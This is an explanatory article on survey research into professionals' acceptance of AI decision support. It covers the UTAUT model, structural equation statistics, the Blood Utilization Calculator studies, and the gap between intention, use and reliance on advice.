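# What predicts professionals' acceptance of AI decision support: performance expectancy, perceived risk and trustworthiness

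## How acceptance surveys and their statistical models work

AI decision support is software that gives advice on a particular case and leaves the decision to a person. Doctors, managers, military officers and judges receive such advice on decisions for which they remain answerable, and researchers have run many questionnaire studies to find out what makes them willing to use it. Most of these studies use the same few concepts and the same family of statistical models, and their results are hard to interpret without some understanding of both.

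At a university hospital in Wisconsin, for example, clinicians who order red blood cells use the Blood Utilization Calculator, a program in the electronic health record. The clinician chooses a target blood level, and the program uses the patient's data to recommend how many units to give to reach it. Giving too many units can cause immune reactions, lung injury or heart failure, and it uses up a scarce supply. Choudhury, Asan and Medow (2022), in *Clinicians’ Perceptions of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Blood Utilization Calculator*, interviewed ten users. One remembered a couple of times when the team had planned to give two units, saw that the program recommended one, reviewed the case and agreed with the program. More often, clinicians who disagreed with a recommendation asked a senior colleague or followed their own judgement.

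Choudhury (2022), in *Factors influencing clinicians' willingness to use an AI-based clinical decision support system*, asked 119 of the calculator's users why a clinician would or would not want to use such a program. The question had practical importance because clinicians accepted only about 49 percent of the recommendations, according to a count from 2018.

"Acceptance" is a broad term for a favourable stance towards using a system. The surveys usually measure only intention to use, which is a person's own report that they plan or are willing to use the system. Intention differs from reliance, which means letting the system's advice determine a particular decision.

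The question now concerns many people. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72 percent of US physicians had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 38 percent in 2023. The survey's headline figure of over 80 percent also includes the 9 percent who were unsure which tools their practice offers. Much of the use is for paperwork and research summaries. Only 17 percent used AI to assist with diagnosis, which is closer to what the blood calculator does. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16 percent of US employees used AI daily in August 2026, including 24 percent of those in professional services.

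### From the technology acceptance model to UTAUT

The concepts in these surveys predate the AI systems being studied. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, addressed a shortage of tested questionnaires for predicting whether people would accept a computer program. Davis proposed that acceptance depends mainly on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that using a system would improve one's job performance, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort. In two studies with 152 users and four programs, Davis cut the questionnaire down to six statements for each belief. People who found a program more useful reported using it more. Perceived ease of use was also associated with reported use, but less strongly. Davis suspected that ease of use increases use largely by making people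 judge a program more useful.

The technology acceptance model centers on two beliefs: that a technology is useful and that it is easy to use. According to Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Technology Acceptance Model*, these beliefs determine the intention to use the technology, and that intention predicts acceptance.

Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, reviewed eight of the rival models of technology acceptance. Together the models contained 32 explanatory concepts, many of them near-duplicates. Davis's concept of usefulness appeared in other models as job-fit, relative advantage or outcome expectations, with almost interchangeable questionnaire statements. Venkatesh and colleagues put statements from all eight models into one questionnaire and gave it to 215 employees at four organisations that were introducing a new system. Use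 was optional for an online meeting manager and a product database, but compulsory for a portfolio analyser at a bank and an accounting system in public administration. Employees answered after training, then one month and three months after the system came into use, while system logs recorded how long they used it.

Most surveys of AI acceptance now adapt the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which has four predictors.

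| Predictor | The belief | A statement from the questionnaire | Acts on | Where UTAUT expects a stronger link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | Using the system will improve my job performance | "I would find the system useful in my job" | Intention | Younger workers, especially men |
| Effort expectancy | The system is easy to use | "I would find the system easy to use" | Intention | Women, older workers, new users |
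| Social influence | People who matter to my work want me to use it | "People who are important to me think that I should use the system" | Intention | Compulsory use, new users, women, older workers |
| Facilitating conditions | My organisation provides the support that use requires | "I have the resources necessary to use the system" | Use itself | Older workers with more experience of the system |

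The last column reflects UTAUT's four moderators: gender, age, experience with the system, and whether use is voluntary.

Venkatesh and colleagues deliberately left out some candidate predictors. Attitude, meaning how much someone likes the system, predicted intention only in models that lacked the beliefs about usefulness and ease, so they treated the apparent link as a by-product of those beliefs. They also dropped anxiety and confidence in one's own computer skills as direct influences on intention. The four predictors don't include trust or perceived risk, the belief that using a system may bring harm or loss. Their absence is understandable for meeting software but a bigger gap for a program that advises on blood, and researchers who study AI often add trust, perceived risk or both.

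Wolfe, Price and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* that UTAUT focuses too much on rational costs and benefits to suit systems that can make people doubt their own competence, so they restore attitude, confidence and anxiety to the model. In their survey of 2,257 professionals at a multinational consulting firm, senior staff were more likely to use AI, but years of experience and world region made no difference to adoption. Among the 1,256 users, beliefs differed little between groups. Wolfe and colleagues compared adoption and beliefs across groups, but they did not test whether a belief matters more to one group than to another, which is what UTAUT's moderators describe.

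### From ratings to path coefficients

All this research relies on respondents' ratings of statements, called items, such as "Using the system increases my productivity." The ratings run from 1 to 7 in the UTAUT questionnaire and from 1 to 5 in Choudhury's. A single item is a noisy measure because people misread it or interpret a word in their own way, so researchers usually ask several versions of the same question and look for what the answers have in common. That common part is the latent construct. Performance expectancy, for example, is a latent construct that researchers can't observe directly, so they estimate it from the pattern of answers.

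A construct's survey items determine what it means in practice, however it is defined. Venkatesh and colleagues kept four items for performance expectancy, one of which is about the chance of getting a raise. A clinician is unlikely to treat that as the same question as whether the blood calculator helps with transfusions.

Reliability is the degree to which the items for one construct agree with one another, with 1 as the maximum. Davis's usefulness items reached 0.98 and the ease-of-use items 0.94. Researchers commonly accept values above 0.70, and every scale in the UTAUT study exceeded that. Even a value of 0.98 doesn't show that the items cover everything users care about, because six near-paraphrases of one sentence will agree almost perfectly whatever they leave out.

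A correlation describes how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Davis found a correlation of 0.63 between usefulness and self-reported use of a program, compared with 0.45 for ease of use. In the UTAUT data, the correlation between performance expectancy and intention rose from 0.38 right after training to 0.44 three months after the system was introduced, while the correlation for effort expectancy fell from 0.34 to 0.24. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. Squaring 0.38 shows that performance expectancy alone was associated with about 14 percent of the variation in intention.

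The trouble with separate correlations is that the beliefs are themselves related. People who find a system useful also tend to find it easy, and a simple correlation gives each belief some credit for the other's work. A path coefficient is an attempt to divide the credit. It is the estimated strength of one link while the other predictors of the same outcome stay constant, usually in standard deviations (a standard deviation being, roughly, the typical distance of a respondent from the average). When Venkatesh and colleagues fitted an extended version of the technology acceptance model to the employees who were free to choose, just after training, they got in effect this equation:

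intention = 0.55 × usefulness + 0.22 × ease of use + 0.02 × social pressure + everything else

If two employees score the same on ease and social pressure, but one scores a standard deviation higher on usefulness, the equation predicts that this employee's intention to use the system will be 0.55 standard deviations higher. One month after the system was introduced, the coefficient for usefulness had risen to 0.60 and the one for ease had dropped to 0.03. By then people knew the system, and their view of how easy it was no longer helped to predict whether they meant to use it.

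Explained variance, written R², is the share of the differences between people that the predictors together account for. It was 38 percent for the equation above, which leaves 62 percent in "everything else". Venkatesh and colleagues report 17 to 53 percent for the eight older models, 69 percent for UTAUT, and 70 percent when they tried UTAUT at two more organisations.

The 69 percent figure is for the full model, including its moderators. Moderators can add a lot to the variance explained. The technology acceptance model explained about 35 percent of the variance in intention without them, and its extended version explained 53 percent once Venkatesh and colleagues let experience and voluntariness change the strength of the links. There is no particular reason to expect 69 percent from a hospital survey that covers the four beliefs but omits the moderators.

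Moderation means that one variable changes the strength of another's effect. Social pressure is the clearest example in the UTAUT data. Just after training, its coefficient was 0.02 where use was voluntary, as in the equation above, and 0.20 where use was compulsory, so an average across the two settings would not have described either accurately.

Mediation means that one belief acts through another. Suppose that expecting more of a system lowers the risk a person sees in it, and that seeing less risk raises the intention to use it. Perceived risk is then the mediator, and the indirect effect of expectation on intention is the product of the coefficients on those two paths. The direct effect is any effect that does not pass through the mediator, and the total effect is the sum of the two.

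A structural equation model is a set of equations that estimates both the constructs, from the survey items, and the links between them in a single step. The researcher first draws arrows to show which beliefs lead to which others. Software then searches for the coefficients that best reproduce the correlations in the answers. Leaving out an arrow sets that direct effect to exactly zero, which is easy to forget when reading the finished diagram.

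The arrows in a model imply a pattern of correlations among the survey items, and a fit index measures how closely that pattern matches the correlations in the data. Two common indices are the comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI). Both compare the model with a baseline in which no items are related, and both are close to 1 when the model fits well. The TLI penalizes complicated models more heavily. Researchers usually want a score of at least 0.90, and many want at least 0.95. A good score is still fairly weak evidence for a model, because several different models can fit the same answers equally well.

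Acceptance studies also commonly report a p-value, which is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true link were zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value does not show whether the link is large enough to matter.

### The Blood Utilization Calculator survey

Choudhury's survey ran from February to July 2021. An email to the hospital's clinicians drew 273 responses. Choudhury asked no further questions of the 154 people who did not use the calculator, which left 119. More than four in five of these were physician residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, and about 90 percent were between 25 and 35. The results therefore describe mostly young doctors at one hospital who already used the calculator, and they leave out the views of any clinicians whose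 doubts kept them from using it.

The model has four parts. Choudhury merged performance expectancy and effort expectancy into one construct, expectancy, so the study cannot separate the belief that the calculator is useful from the belief that it is easy to use. Perceived risk covered harm from a wrong recommendation. The survey measured the other two parts, a general view of whether AI improves patient outcomes and the intention to use the calculator, with one item each, so their reliability cannot be checked.

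The respondents saw little risk in the calculator. On the 5-point scale, their average agreement was 1.95 that it could put them at risk and 1.83 that it could put their patients at risk. They found it easy to learn and use (about 3.8) and agreed only mildly that it helped them achieve important clinical tasks (3.33). Because so many answers were near the bottom of the risk scale, any link between perceived risk and intention mostly reflects differences between clinicians who saw hardly any risk and clinicians who saw a little. It is unknown whether the same link would hold among people who think a system is dangerous.

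Such low ratings also make fear an unlikely reason for turning down half of the recommendations. Interviews by Choudhury and colleagues suggest that clinicians rejected recommendations because the calculator did not suit some of their cases. It is not meant for patients with internal bleeding or sickle cell disease, or for ordering blood ahead of scheduled surgery, but some clinicians tried it in such cases and then had to work around it. None of the survey's constructs covers whether the tool is suited to the patient.

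Now the paths. From expectancy to perceived risk the coefficient was −0.49, and from perceived risk to intention it was −0.34, both with p-values below 0.001. The indirect effect is their product:

−0.49 × −0.34 ≈ 0.17

If two clinicians have the same general view of AI but one is a standard deviation higher on expectancy, the model predicts that this clinician sees about half a standard deviation less risk in the calculator, and that the lower perceived risk goes with an intention to use it that is 0.17 standard deviations higher. This effect is modest and, with 119 respondents, imprecise. Dividing the estimate by its reported z-value of 2.87 gives an approximate standard error (the usual margin of sampling error), which implies a rough 95 percent interval of 0.05 to 0.29.

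The general view of AI has a similar but smaller effect. Its path to perceived risk was −0.23, which gives an indirect effect of 0.08 on intention. Choudhury reports a p-value below 0.001 for this path, but the reported z-value of −2.65 corresponds to about 0.008, which is still significant by the usual standard. Choudhury also acknowledges signs of common method bias, the distortion that can arise when every measure comes from a single questionnaire.

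The model had a CFI of 0.88 and a TLI of 0.83, a fit that Choudhury calls marginal. The measurement model, which tests whether the items form the intended constructs, fit much better when checked separately, with a CFI of 0.99 and a TLI of 0.98. This suggests, but does not prove, that the weaker fit comes from the hypothesized relationships between the constructs.

Choudhury's model seems to lack a direct path from expectancy to intention. Both the technology acceptance model and UTAUT rest on the claim that people intend to use what they find useful, which would be such a path. None of Choudhury's four hypotheses proposes it, and of the five effects in the results table, the only one that connects expectancy with intention goes through perceived risk. The abstract mentions direct effects on intention, but the only one with a reported number is the effect of risk.

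If Choudhury did leave out the direct path from expectancy to intention, the model fixed that path at zero and attributed any link between the two to perceived risk. The finding of mediation would then be partly a product of the design. Risk may mediate some of expectancy's influence, but a model without the direct path cannot show whether it mediates all of that influence or only a small fraction. Perceived risk would also be the only construct with a direct path to intention, so the explained variance would be 0.34 squared, or about 12 percent, which is far below the 2003 figures.

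The −0.34 itself becomes doubtful as well. Clinicians who expect more of the calculator also see less risk in it, so without a direct path the coefficient for risk absorbs some of what expectancy does on its own. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that expectancy raises intention directly by 0.30 and that the real effect of risk is only −0.19. Leaving the general view of AI aside, the correlation between risk and intention would then be

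−0.19 + (−0.49 × 0.30) ≈ −0.34

A model without the direct path would give an estimate of about −0.34 for risk, as Choudhury's does. But the true indirect effect would be 0.09 instead of 0.17, and the direct effect would be about three times as large as the indirect one. A hospital that relied on the published model might focus on reassuring clinicians about safety when making the tool more useful would increase acceptance more. Adding the path, estimating the model again and comparing the fit would test for this problem. Choudhury has posted the analysis code and offers the raw data, so the check should not be difficult.

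Models can also differ in which variable they treat as the mediator. *Effect of risk, expectancy, and trust on clinicians’ intent* (Choudhury, Asan and Medow, 2022) reports on a 2021 survey about the same calculator, but its model makes trust the mediator. Perceived risk lowers trust, expectancy raises it, and trust passes both influences on to intention. The other paper treats perceived risk as a mediator instead. The expected links were significant in both papers, so significance alone is a poor reason to prefer either model.

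## Intention, use and reliance

The blood calculator survey measured intention to use the calculator, but Choudhury labels this outcome "Use of BUC" (the calculator's initials) in the results table. This kind of slip is easy to make because researchers use "acceptance" for at least four things: a favourable attitude to a system, an intention to use it, actual use, and reliance on a particular piece of its advice.

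### Four meanings of acceptance

Professionals' intention to use a tool, their actual use of it and their reliance on its advice can differ widely. A doctor might like a diagnostic tool and intend to keep using it, but override half of its advice. An office employee might distrust a tool that the firm has made compulsory, but run it on every case and do what it recommends.

| Meaning | Question or record that measures it | The doctor | The employee |
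|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude | Agreement that using the tool is a good idea | High | Low |
| Intention to use | Agreement that one plans to use it in the next two months | High | High, because the job requires it |
| Actual use | A log of how often or how long the tool runs, or the person's own report | High | High |
| Reliance | The share of recommendations followed, or how far advice changed a decision | About half | Nearly complete |

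An attitude survey would count the doctor as accepting the tool and the employee as rejecting it, but a record of recommendations followed would show the employee relying on it much more. Measures of intention and use can't distinguish the two. The doctor's lower reliance is not necessarily a problem, since overriding a tool is sensible when it does not suit the patient, as was sometimes the case with the blood calculator.

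An employee who follows a tool's advice because of a firm's rule is relying on the tool without trusting it. Trust involves a willingness to be vulnerable to the tool's errors because one expects it to do well. If the firm dropped the rule, the employee would probably stop relying on the tool.

Questions about attitude and intention often appear together, and people tend to answer them alike. In *Qualitative study on physicians’ acceptance of a clinical decision support system* (2025), 17 physicians discussed a program that helps them manage anaemia in dialysis patients. All 17 appreciated having the program, which is an attitude. All 17 also intended to keep using it, and 16 intended to use it whenever possible. Because the answers were so uniform, neither measure can help explain why one physician might follow the program's advice more often than another.

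In *An exploratory study of factors influencing the use of Generative AI*, Heavin, Phillips-Wren and Jefferson (2026) set out to find what influences people's actual use of language models for decisions. They analysed 215 survey responses collected between October 2023 and July 2024, so the respondents were judging the models of that period. The outcome they analysed was an attitude, measured by a single item asking whether the respondent thought it "a good idea" to use ChatGPT or a similar model to support their own decisions. The survey also asked how often people used the models (59 percent did so only once or twice a week), but the researchers did not use frequency as the outcome in their analysis.

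Heavin and colleagues sorted nine other items into groups that they named trust, usefulness and values. The values items measured whether respondents felt that using a language model conflicted with their own values. All three groups helped predict the answer to the "good idea" item, with coefficients of 0.43 for trust, 0.24 for usefulness and −0.19 for a conflict with values. Trust alone explained 37 percent of the variation in answers, which rose to 45 percent when usefulness was added and 47 percent when values were added as well.

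An extra two percentage points is not much support for Heavin and colleagues' description of values as a "missing link" with a strong effect. The order of entry also matters, because the three groups of items correlate with one another at 0.56 to 0.71. Trust went in first, so the 37 percent includes everything it shares with the other two and overstates what trust contributes by itself.

The survey is weak evidence about professionals because undergraduates could take part, 60 percent of respondents were between 18 and 24, and only 44 percent used language models for work. Among these mostly young users, those who trusted a language model and found it useful were also more likely to think it a good idea to consult one about a decision. The survey does not show whether they went on to consult one or what they did with the answer.

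### How well intention predicts use

One pooled estimate suggests that intention and use are correlated closely enough for intention to be a good substitute for use, but it is based on only three samples, with 478 people in total. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Dingel, Kleine and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies of health workers and medical students, with 3,871 participants in 18 separate samples. In the three samples that measured both intention and use, the correlation was 0.75, or 0.85 after correction for measurement error.

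The correction deals with noise in the questionnaires. Random error in either scale makes an observed correlation smaller than the correlation between the things the scales are meant to measure, so the analyst divides by a number that reflects the scales' reliability:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of intention scale × reliability of use scale)

With reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.80, for example, the divisor is about 0.885, and an observed correlation of 0.75 becomes 0.85. The formula corrects only for random error. If people answer both sets of questions similarly because they are in a good mood or want to seem consistent, that similarity has already raised the observed correlation, and the correction enlarges its effect.

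The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few samples. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.63 to 1.00. Intention would account for about 40 percent of the variation in use at the lower end and all of it at the upper end.

A more basic question is how the original studies measured use. Dingel and colleagues cite a survey from China as evidence that intention predicts use. Its 307 participants would make up almost two thirds of the 478 people in the pooled estimate. The survey, *Radiation Oncologists’ Perceptions of Adopting an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Technology* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2021), asked radiation oncologists and medical students about software that outlines tumours on scans before radiotherapy. The doctor can accept the outline or correct it. Intention and use correlated at 0.785, and the two scales had the reliabilities in the example above.

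The survey measured use only by self-report, with three yes-or-no questions in the same questionnaire as the intention items. Because 184 of the 307 respondents had never used the software, Zhai and colleagues gave them a different version, in which "I have already used the automated contouring system" became "I am preparing to use the automated contouring system". Preparing to use something is very close to planning to use it in the next two months, which was one of the intention items. For 60 percent of the sample, the correlation between intention and use is therefore partly a correlation between two measures of intention.

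The people who had used the software reported past use and future intentions. An intention to use it in the next two months can't have caused somebody to try it last year. It seems more likely that a good experience with the software led to the intention.

The remaining questions about use were whether the respondent recommended the software to others, which sounds more like an attitude, and whether they had ever overridden it or would do so. Zhai and colleagues list the same coding for all three answers, so a doctor who has overridden the software apparently scores higher on use. That makes some sense, since a doctor has to run the software to override it, but if the score were read as a measure of reliance, overriding should lower it.

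Zhai and colleagues also report the path from intention to use as 0.235 and label it standardized, which would make intention a fairly weak predictor of use. The label is almost certainly wrong. The only other predictor of use in the model has a coefficient of 0.004, so a standardized path from intention would have to be close to the correlation between intention and use, which is 0.785. The 0.235 is probably in raw units, meaning that one more point on the seven-point intention scale goes with about a quarter of a point more on a use scale that runs from 1 to 2.

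A Danish team, Eiskjær, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), handled almost the same three questions differently in *Usability and performance expectancy govern spine surgeons’ use*. In 2021 they surveyed 62 spine surgeons about PROPOSE, a program that predicts patients' outcomes after an operation, including pain, walking distance and return to work. Only 19 of the surgeons had used it, so the team decided they could not assess use and left it out of their main model. The model therefore explains only intention, although the paper's title refers to use. Most of the surgeons formed that intention from a six-slide presentation that gave no information about how accurate the predictions were.

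Eiskjær and colleagues also note that surgeons can consult several decision aids for spinal surgery free online, but that researchers who measured traffic to the website of one of them, the Dialogue Support System, detected almost none. This suggests that free access is not enough to produce use. The traffic data can't show the size of the gap between intention and use without a survey of what the same surgeons had intended.

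People can state an intention to use a system before they have tried it. In *Factors Influencing Health Workers’ Acceptance of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 89 health workers and medical students in Thailand watched a demonstration video of a proposed system for preventive care. Afterwards, 70 of them said they definitely intended to use it if it became available. Among the medical students, 95 percent of those in their sixth year were comfortable with adopting it, compared with 68 percent of those in their fifth. They all answered before they could encounter problems in using the system, such as a slow login, a missing laboratory value or a recommendation they thought was wrong.

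Professionals can't act on an intention to use AI if the tool isn't available. *Medical Practitioners' Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) examines why doctors at a large referral hospital in the capital of China's poorest province used AI so little. Of seven candidate predictors, only social influence predicted willingness to adopt it. Interviews then revealed a simpler explanation for the low use, which a survey of willingness alone would have missed. Few of the staff knew about the technology, and the hospital had hardly deployed it. The researchers blamed administrators for neither acquiring the tools nor training people to use them.

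Self-reports of use have their own limits even where the tools are common. The *ROECSG report* covers 80 people who work in radiation oncology in the United States, surveyed in 2025. Of these, 68 used AI, and ten of the other twelve intended to adopt it within a year. The researchers recruited at professional meetings and through mailing lists, and they think this attracted engaged practitioners and raised the share who used AI. That share also gives the same weight to a doctor who uses AI for every patient as to one who uses it now and then, and the researchers describe AI's integration into the work as "broad but shallow".

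A better test would measure intention first and then log what the same people do. The 2003 UTAUT study came close to this design by using system logs, but surveys of clinical AI have mostly used weaker designs. Dingel and colleagues note that the field relies mainly on one-time questionnaires, and they warn that some practitioners who say they intend to use a tool may hesitate when it arrives. So the 0.85 is good evidence that people describe their plans and their use consistently, but much weaker evidence that plans turn into use.

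### Voluntary and compulsory use

All of this assumes that people can choose whether to use the system. When an organisation makes a tool compulsory, an employee who dislikes it can still honestly agree with the statement "I will use the system in the next two months", because the job requires it. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study in cancer care, treats use as "a strong signal of acceptance". That is a fair reading only if the staff were free not to use the tool, since compulsory use indicates compliance instead.

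Mandatory use also makes the correlation between intention and use hard to measure or interpret. If everyone must run the tool on every case, their rates of use are identical, so the correlation can't be calculated. If use is logged in minutes or sessions instead, the differences mostly reflect who had more cases.

UTAUT predicts that social influence matters more where use is compulsory. This is still an open question for clinical AI, because Dingel and colleagues found fewer than three samples that would let them compare compulsory with voluntary use.

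In the Danish survey, 19 surgeons knew PROPOSE, and its use had been "almost mandatory" for them for a time. The link between social influence and intention differed between these surgeons and the other 43 (p = 0.01). Eiskjær and colleagues infer that intention to use such a program would rise if hospital leaders made it compulsory. They may be right, but for the reason just given, a rise in intention would not show that surgeons had come to think better of the program.

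The statistical evidence is weak too. Eiskjær and colleagues divided the surgeons in six ways and compared the paths each time. If they tested all five paths in the model, they made thirty comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower about a quarter of the time. The surgeons who had used the program were also older and more experienced than the rest, so compulsion was not the only difference between the groups.

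### Override rates and weight of advice

Measuring reliance requires a record of decisions. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, or its complement, the acceptance rate, which was 49 percent for the blood calculator. These rates describe behaviour, so they measure reliance better than any questionnaire, but they don't show how often the advice changed a decision.

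An acceptance rate doesn't show how often a program changed clinicians' decisions. Suppose that clinicians receive 100 recommendations and their final orders match 49 of them, an acceptance rate of 49 percent. If the clinicians had planned something different every time, the program changed 49 decisions. If in 40 cases they had already planned what the program then recommended, the program changed only nine of the 60 decisions on which they disagreed, or 15 percent.

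To separate agreement from influence, a researcher has to know what the person would have done without the advice. In experiments on advice-taking, participants therefore give a first answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. The weight of advice is the part of the distance between the first answer and the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

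A clinician who plans four units of blood, sees a recommendation of two and orders three has moved one unit out of a possible two:

(3 − 4) / (2 − 4) = 0.5

The table compares this measure with a simple record of overrides.

| Units first planned | Units recommended | Units ordered | Weight of advice | Override record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Overridden |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | Overridden |
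| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Accepted |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Undefined | Accepted |

In the override record, a clinician who ignores the advice looks the same as one who moves halfway towards it. The clinician in the last row appears as having accepted the advice, although it changed nothing. The weight of advice has no value in that row because the clinician's first choice already matched the recommendation, and researchers have to exclude such cases or handle them separately. Values can also fall outside 0 to 1. A clinician who moves away from the recommendation and orders five units scores −0.5, and one who overshoots it and orders one unit scores 1.5.

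A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half the people adopt it completely and half ignore it. A hospital would presumably want to respond to these groups differently. The formula works only for numerical answers. For a choice such as whether to operate, the nearest equivalent is how often people switch to the recommended option after first choosing another.

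The main practical difficulty in measuring weight of advice is finding out what the clinician would have decided before seeing the recommendation. Ordinary hospital records contain the final order and perhaps the recommendation, but not this first answer. Researchers can ask for it in an experiment, although writing an answer down may make people more inclined to stick to it. A high weight of advice also does not mean that the decision was good, since a person who fully adopts a wrong recommendation still scores 1.

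Testing whether intention predicts reliance requires measuring both in the same people. A researcher could ask doctors about their intentions, give them a series of cases with advice, and correlate each doctor's intention score with their average weight of advice. Nobody can match clinicians' stated intentions with their records of accepting or overriding the blood calculator, because the count of accepted recommendations predates the survey and the survey collected no identifying information.

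## Performance expectancy

Performance expectancy is the belief that using a system will improve one's own job performance. It can therefore be low even when the system is accurate, easy to use and popular.

Suppose that a program checks X-rays for fractures in an emergency department. It is right in 95 percent of cases, and the doctors on duty are right in 88 percent. Its results appear in the patient's record automatically, so using it takes no effort, and the doctors are enthusiastic about AI. But the results take an hour to arrive, and by then the doctors have decided how to treat nine patients out of ten. Even if they adopted every result that came in time, their accuracy would be

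0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 95 = 88.7 percent

That is an improvement of 0.7 percentage points instead of seven, so a doctor who expects little from this program has judged it correctly. Faster results would give doctors a good reason to expect more, but advertising the 95 percent figure would not.

People can rate a program highly on performance expectancy even if it is no more accurate than they are, because one UTAUT item is about whether the system helps them finish tasks more quickly. They can also form an expectation without any accuracy figures, as most of the Danish spine surgeons did after their six-slide presentation.

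Questionnaires use differently worded items to measure usefulness, ease of use and trust. *Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports a survey of people who had used such software in primary care. In that survey, "Using the system improved the quality of patient care" is an item about usefulness, "It was easy to integrate the system into my workflow" is about ease of use, and "I trusted the outputs provided by the system" is about trust. The items don't separate these ideas perfectly, since an emergency doctor annoyed by late results might give a low rating to either of the first two.

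General enthusiasm for AI poorly predicts what someone thinks of a particular system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians worked with an AI that sorted patients, rated its reliability, and completed a standard questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Positive attitudes to AI correlated with reliability ratings at 0.37, so the two shared only about 14 percent of their variation.

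### The pooled evidence on clinicians

The most detailed figures on performance expectancy among clinicians come from the meta-analysis by Dingel and colleagues, which also produced the pooled correlation between intention and use. Its last literature search was in November 2023, so respondents were judging AI from before that date, or in some cases just the idea of AI. Four of the 17 studies did not specify a type of system. Eleven studies took place in Asia, including six in China, while three took place in Europe and only one in the United States.

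The table gives each predictor's correlation with intention to use, after correction for measurement error.

| Predictor | Samples | Corrected correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Performance expectancy | 16 | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Social influence | 15 | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.72 |
| Facilitating conditions | 6 | 0.66 | 0.42 to 0.90 |
| Attitude | 9 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.73 |
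| Effort expectancy | 15 | 0.55 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Innovativeness | 5 | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| Perceived risk | 10 | −0.21 | −0.35 to −0.08 |
| Anxiety | 3 | −0.41 | −0.98 to 0.15 |

Innovativeness here means a person's readiness to try new technology. The estimate for anxiety comes from only 391 people and its interval includes zero, so the link could be positive or negative. The correlation for perceived risk is surprisingly small, perhaps partly because the studies asked about different kinds of loss.

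Clinicians who expect a system to improve their work are much more likely to say they intend to use it. But the correlations alone don't show that performance expectancy is the strongest predictor, since social influence and facilitating conditions have the same correlation with intention, and the interval for trust overlaps with the one for performance expectancy.

The link between performance expectancy and intention is also fairly consistent across settings. Dingel and colleagues estimated an 80 percent credibility interval for each predictor, which is the range that should contain the true correlation in 80 percent of settings. For performance expectancy it runs from 0.50 to 0.82, so the link is strong in most settings. Social influence has almost the same range (0.52 to 0.80). The range for effort expectancy is much wider (0.27 to 0.83), so ease of use seems to matter much more in some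 settings than in others. The type of system may partly explain this variation, since the correlation for effort expectancy was 0.72 for purely diagnostic systems and 0.41 for those that also recommended treatment. The correlation for performance expectancy did not clearly differ between the two types (0.71 and 0.62).

Dingel and colleagues found no support for UTAUT's prediction that performance expectancy matters more to younger workers and to men, but their test was weak. They compared whole samples by average age or percentage of women, and had only four samples for the age comparison. Comparing samples this way could easily hide a difference between individual men and women.

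The pooled figures may be slightly too high. When Dingel and colleagues added studies to the analysis one at a time, from most to least precise, five of the estimates drifted upward. They concluded that the drift did not change their results, because the second half of the studies made little difference.

### Dividing the credit among related beliefs

Dingel and colleagues compared the predictors using relative weights. A predictor's relative weight is its share of the explained variation in intention. The method uses a rule to divide the variation that predictors explain in common.

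The two strongest predictors in the table can illustrate the rule. Performance expectancy alone accounts for 0.66², or 44 percent, of the variation in intention, and trust alone accounts for 0.73², or 53 percent. These add up to 97 percent, which would leave almost nothing for anything else. But people who expect more of a system also tend to trust it more. If the two beliefs correlate at 0.60 (an invented figure), together they account for only 61 percent. Performance expectancy adds 8 points to what trust explains, trust adds 17 points to what performance expectancy explains, and the remaining 36 points could belong to either. With two predictors, the method splits the common part equally:

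performance expectancy: 8 + 18 = 26 points

trust: 17 + 18 = 35 points

The calculation is more complicated with more predictors, but it still divides the common part among them. Analysts usually rescale the results so they add to 100 percent. In this example, performance expectancy would get 26/61, or about 43 percent.

Too few studies measured all nine predictors together, so Dingel and colleagues ran five separate models. The middle column shows how much of the variation in intention each model explained, and the last three columns show how that explained variation was divided.

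| Predictors in the model | Variation explained | Performance expectancy | Trust | Facilitating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four UTAUT predictors | 50% | 31% | Not included | 26% |
| UTAUT, attitude, perceived risk | 51% | 24% | Not included | 25% |
| UTAUT without facilitating conditions, trust, innovativeness | 54% | 23% | 35% | Not included |
| UTAUT, trust, perceived risk | 60% | 19% | 33% | 22% |
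| UTAUT, trust, anxiety | 63% | 19% | 29% | 20% |

Performance expectancy has the largest share among the four UTAUT predictors. When trust is added, performance expectancy's share falls to between 19 and 23 percent, and trust has the largest share. Dingel and colleagues write that performance expectancy comes second in all three models with trust, but in their figures facilitating conditions rank slightly higher in the two models that contain both. The gap is small, but it might matter to a hospital choosing between promoting a tool's benefits and paying for technical support.

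Some of the fall from 31 to 19 percent occurs simply because the total is split among six predictors instead of four. When trust and perceived risk are added to the model, performance expectancy accounts for 11 percent of all the variation in intention, down from 16 percent, and its coefficient drops from 0.31 to 0.18.

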